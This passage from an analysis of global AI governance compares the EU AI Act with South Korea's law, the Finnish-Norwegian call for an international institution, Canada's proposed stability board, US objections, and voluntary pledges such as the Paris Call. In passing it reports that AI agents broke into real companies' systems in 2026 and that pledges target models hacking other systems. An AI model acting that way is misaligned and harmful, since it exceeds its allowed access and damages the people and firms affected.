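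South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, looks more like the EU's law. It imposes special duties for high-impact uses and for systems above a compute threshold, and it requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so a government can evidently adopt the EU's categories without the penalties that make companies take them seriously.

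This modestly supports the Brussels effect. Parts of the EU's approach appear elsewhere, though it is hard to show that they came from Brussels, and neither California nor South Korea adopted fines on anything like the EU's scale. The power to impose such large fines is the one a wider body would find hardest to acquire, and market pressure does not seem to be spreading it.

### The proposals of late 2026

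After the summer's incidents with AI agents, several governments called for an international institution. Finland and Norway made the broadest proposal on 21 September, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The proposal had 20 countries behind it at launch, including the two sponsors, though some accounts describe 20 others joining them. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. Von der Leyen also signed, for the Commission.

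The signatories want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Setting standards resembles the Office's work on the Code. Verification could come close to the Office's power to evaluate models, but "enable" leaves open whether the institution would have inspectors or help governments check one another. The call does not propose fines, binding orders or a power to withdraw a model.

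In other respects it goes further than EU law. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for qualified outside evaluators, while the Code allows exceptions to outside evaluation. The Act also has no procedure for convening governments when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Such a meeting might be more useful than a fine two years later if the risk could spread across borders in days.

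Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, so the Act already applies there. The other 12, which include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye, have a combined population of more than 300 million. If they and the whole EU closed their markets to developers that refused inspection, the coalition would have considerable influence even without the United States or China. The call does not commit them to do so. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and France were not on the list at launch.

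Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a safety organisation with his international counterparts by 22 September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). A day later he seemed reluctant to claim a leading role for Canada. By 3 December he was telling journalists that something had to be set up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026). Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* describes both men as promoting the idea internationally.

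Solomon's reported remarks leave the board's powers unclear, but its name suggests the Financial Stability Board as a model, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and some others. It agrees on standards and reviews how members apply them, but it cannot bind or fine banks. A technology board built the same way would copy the Office's work on standards and its monitoring of risks across the industry, but not its powers to request information, conduct evaluations, issue orders or impose fines.

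Such a board could still be useful. Financial regulators learned in 2008 that nobody had been watching how risks passed from one country to another. AI incidents can also cross borders, since a test in California can damage a company in Paris. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). But the Financial Stability Board coordinates regulators that already have strong powers at home, and many members of a technology board would have no such regulator.

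The EU is pursuing global AI governance through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress would offer a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Virkkunen argued that incidents like the Hugging Face breach are often international and likely to recur.

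The reported EU effort does not include a plan to give another body the Commission's powers. Its most specific proposals are in the Finnish and Norwegian call that von der Leyen signed, which covers only standards, verification and meetings. The November open letter also asked EU leaders to back Canada's board. The EU could reasonably do so while enforcing its own law, since an international body without powers of its own would depend on members that have them.

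The closest the UN has to such a body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which produced a brief on the Hugging Face incident just before the General Assembly. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports the panel's warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The EU's Scientific Panel can send the AI Office an alert that may lead to a compulsory evaluation, but no UN body can order tests at a developer in response to a warning from the UN panel.

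### The American objections

At the General Assembly on 22 September, Donald Trump responded to calls for oversight by saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which he now calls superintelligence. He said the people who warn about AI are the same ones who predicted disaster from global warming. Revell (2026) reports in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* that he also promised to make sure the United States wins the technology.

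A week later, after meeting the heads of leading AI companies, he gave reporters a more practical reason, which was that the models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors.

These objections vary in strength. The comparison with climate change does not account for the evidence from summer 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Complexity is a real problem for inspectors but hardly a decisive one, since Britain's AI Security Institute regularly tests frontier models and Anthropic had promised Trump's own administration access to its models before release.

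The objection to outside control is much stronger beyond the EU. Most of the leading developers are American, so a global regulator would give other countries a vote on an industry that the United States regards as vital to its security. The US government would also be handing over a power it already uses, which European governments did not have to do.

The change in Congress may not help as much as Brussels hopes. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the president still decides whether to ratify it. Congress could pass a domestic law instead, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. A domestic law would also give powers to American officials rather than an international body. It could still make cooperation easier, since the EU would have a counterpart with similar duties to enforce.

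American companies are less opposed to international oversight than their government is. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI went to the UN to ask for oversight. Their support matters politically, though calling for oversight in general commits a company to little until somebody proposes a specific inspector with specific rights.

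Britain has also been reluctant, and joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A British spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. In November 2026 Britain instead agreed a bilateral statement with Norway covering computing power, defence, AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Two allies can discuss defence and AI security much more easily than a body with 20 members can.

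### Two voluntary pledges

The Trump administration's alternative is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to accept outside evaluation and to have a committee of independent board members review internal reports on these controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

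Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call of 9 November, which President Emmanuel Macron organised. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing their non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which would give outsiders more information than the Code does.

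The signatories of the Paris Call leave oversight to "competent national authorities" and promise to comply with the safety standards those authorities set or recognise. In France this adds little to the AI Act. For work an American developer does in the United States, the promise can be no stricter than American standards. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the text has no means of enforcement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign.

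| Developer | EU Code of Practice | White House commitment | Paris Call, at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |

The White House got Meta to sign its commitment in one meeting, while the Code took nine months and Meta never signed it. A short text that no regulator enforces is easy to sign. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitment "a start", and voluntary promises do sometimes become the basis of a law, much as developers' own safety frameworks helped to shape the Code.

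In the case of the Hugging Face breach, the White House commitment would have OpenAI's own board committee review reports on the company's controls. The Paris Call would encourage the company to share information about the incident. Neither gives an outsider a right to demand OpenAI's records, such as the Commission has under the AI Act.

American consumer law could give the pledges some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and a broken public promise may count as deception. Trump left the agency off his list of enforcers, but its October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic came only two weeks after the White House meeting. This route works best against a clear promise, because it would be difficult to prove a breach by a company that has only agreed to "robust internal controls".

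### Mistakes and capture

A central regulator's mistakes affect every country it covers. If a national authority wrongly banned a model, businesses in other countries could keep using it, and their experience might show that the ban was unnecessary. If the Commission orders a withdrawal, the whole EU loses the model. An overly lenient decision would reach just as far. If the Office accepted a test that missed a dangerous ability, no national authority would be responsible for checking compliance with the same duty again.

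Hearings and court review protect companies quite well against excessive action, though a final ruling may come long after the developer has replaced the model. Protection against inaction is much weaker. A private party can sue the Commission for inaction only in narrow circumstances, so an author or a hospital harmed by a badly tested model could rarely force the Commission to open a case. The Ombudsman can criticise maladministration but cannot order an evaluation. The Office does not have to explain why it closed an alert from the Scientific Panel. These gaps matter because a captured regulator usually does too little, and inaction leaves no decision for a court to review.

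The Office could be captured without bribery. Its officials may come to share the developers' view of what is reasonable, because they need the developers' knowledge, negotiate with them in private and discuss the Code with them in a taskforce that has no other members. The EU does restrict conflicts of interest among outside experts and Scientific Panel members, and it has a channel for whistleblowers.

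A global body would face both dangers with fewer safeguards, since it would probably have no equivalent of the EU's courts or elected parliament. Governments as well as companies could capture it, because a treaty organisation depends on its members' contributions, and the richest members may host the developers it inspects. It might also replace existing independent checks. When the AI Office had no access to Mythos in spring 2026, the British institute had already tested the model and published the results. If a single international body had been the only evaluator and Anthropic had refused it access, people outside the company might not have known what the model could do.

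Deep access creates a security problem. The Commission can ask to inspect a model's weights, and every additional place that handles them is another target for theft. The EU can manage this risk because its member governments mostly trust one another. In a body that included both the United States and China, each would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing the model. Inspectors could do some of their work on the developer's premises, without taking copies, but the two governments would still have to agree on who may enter and what they may see.
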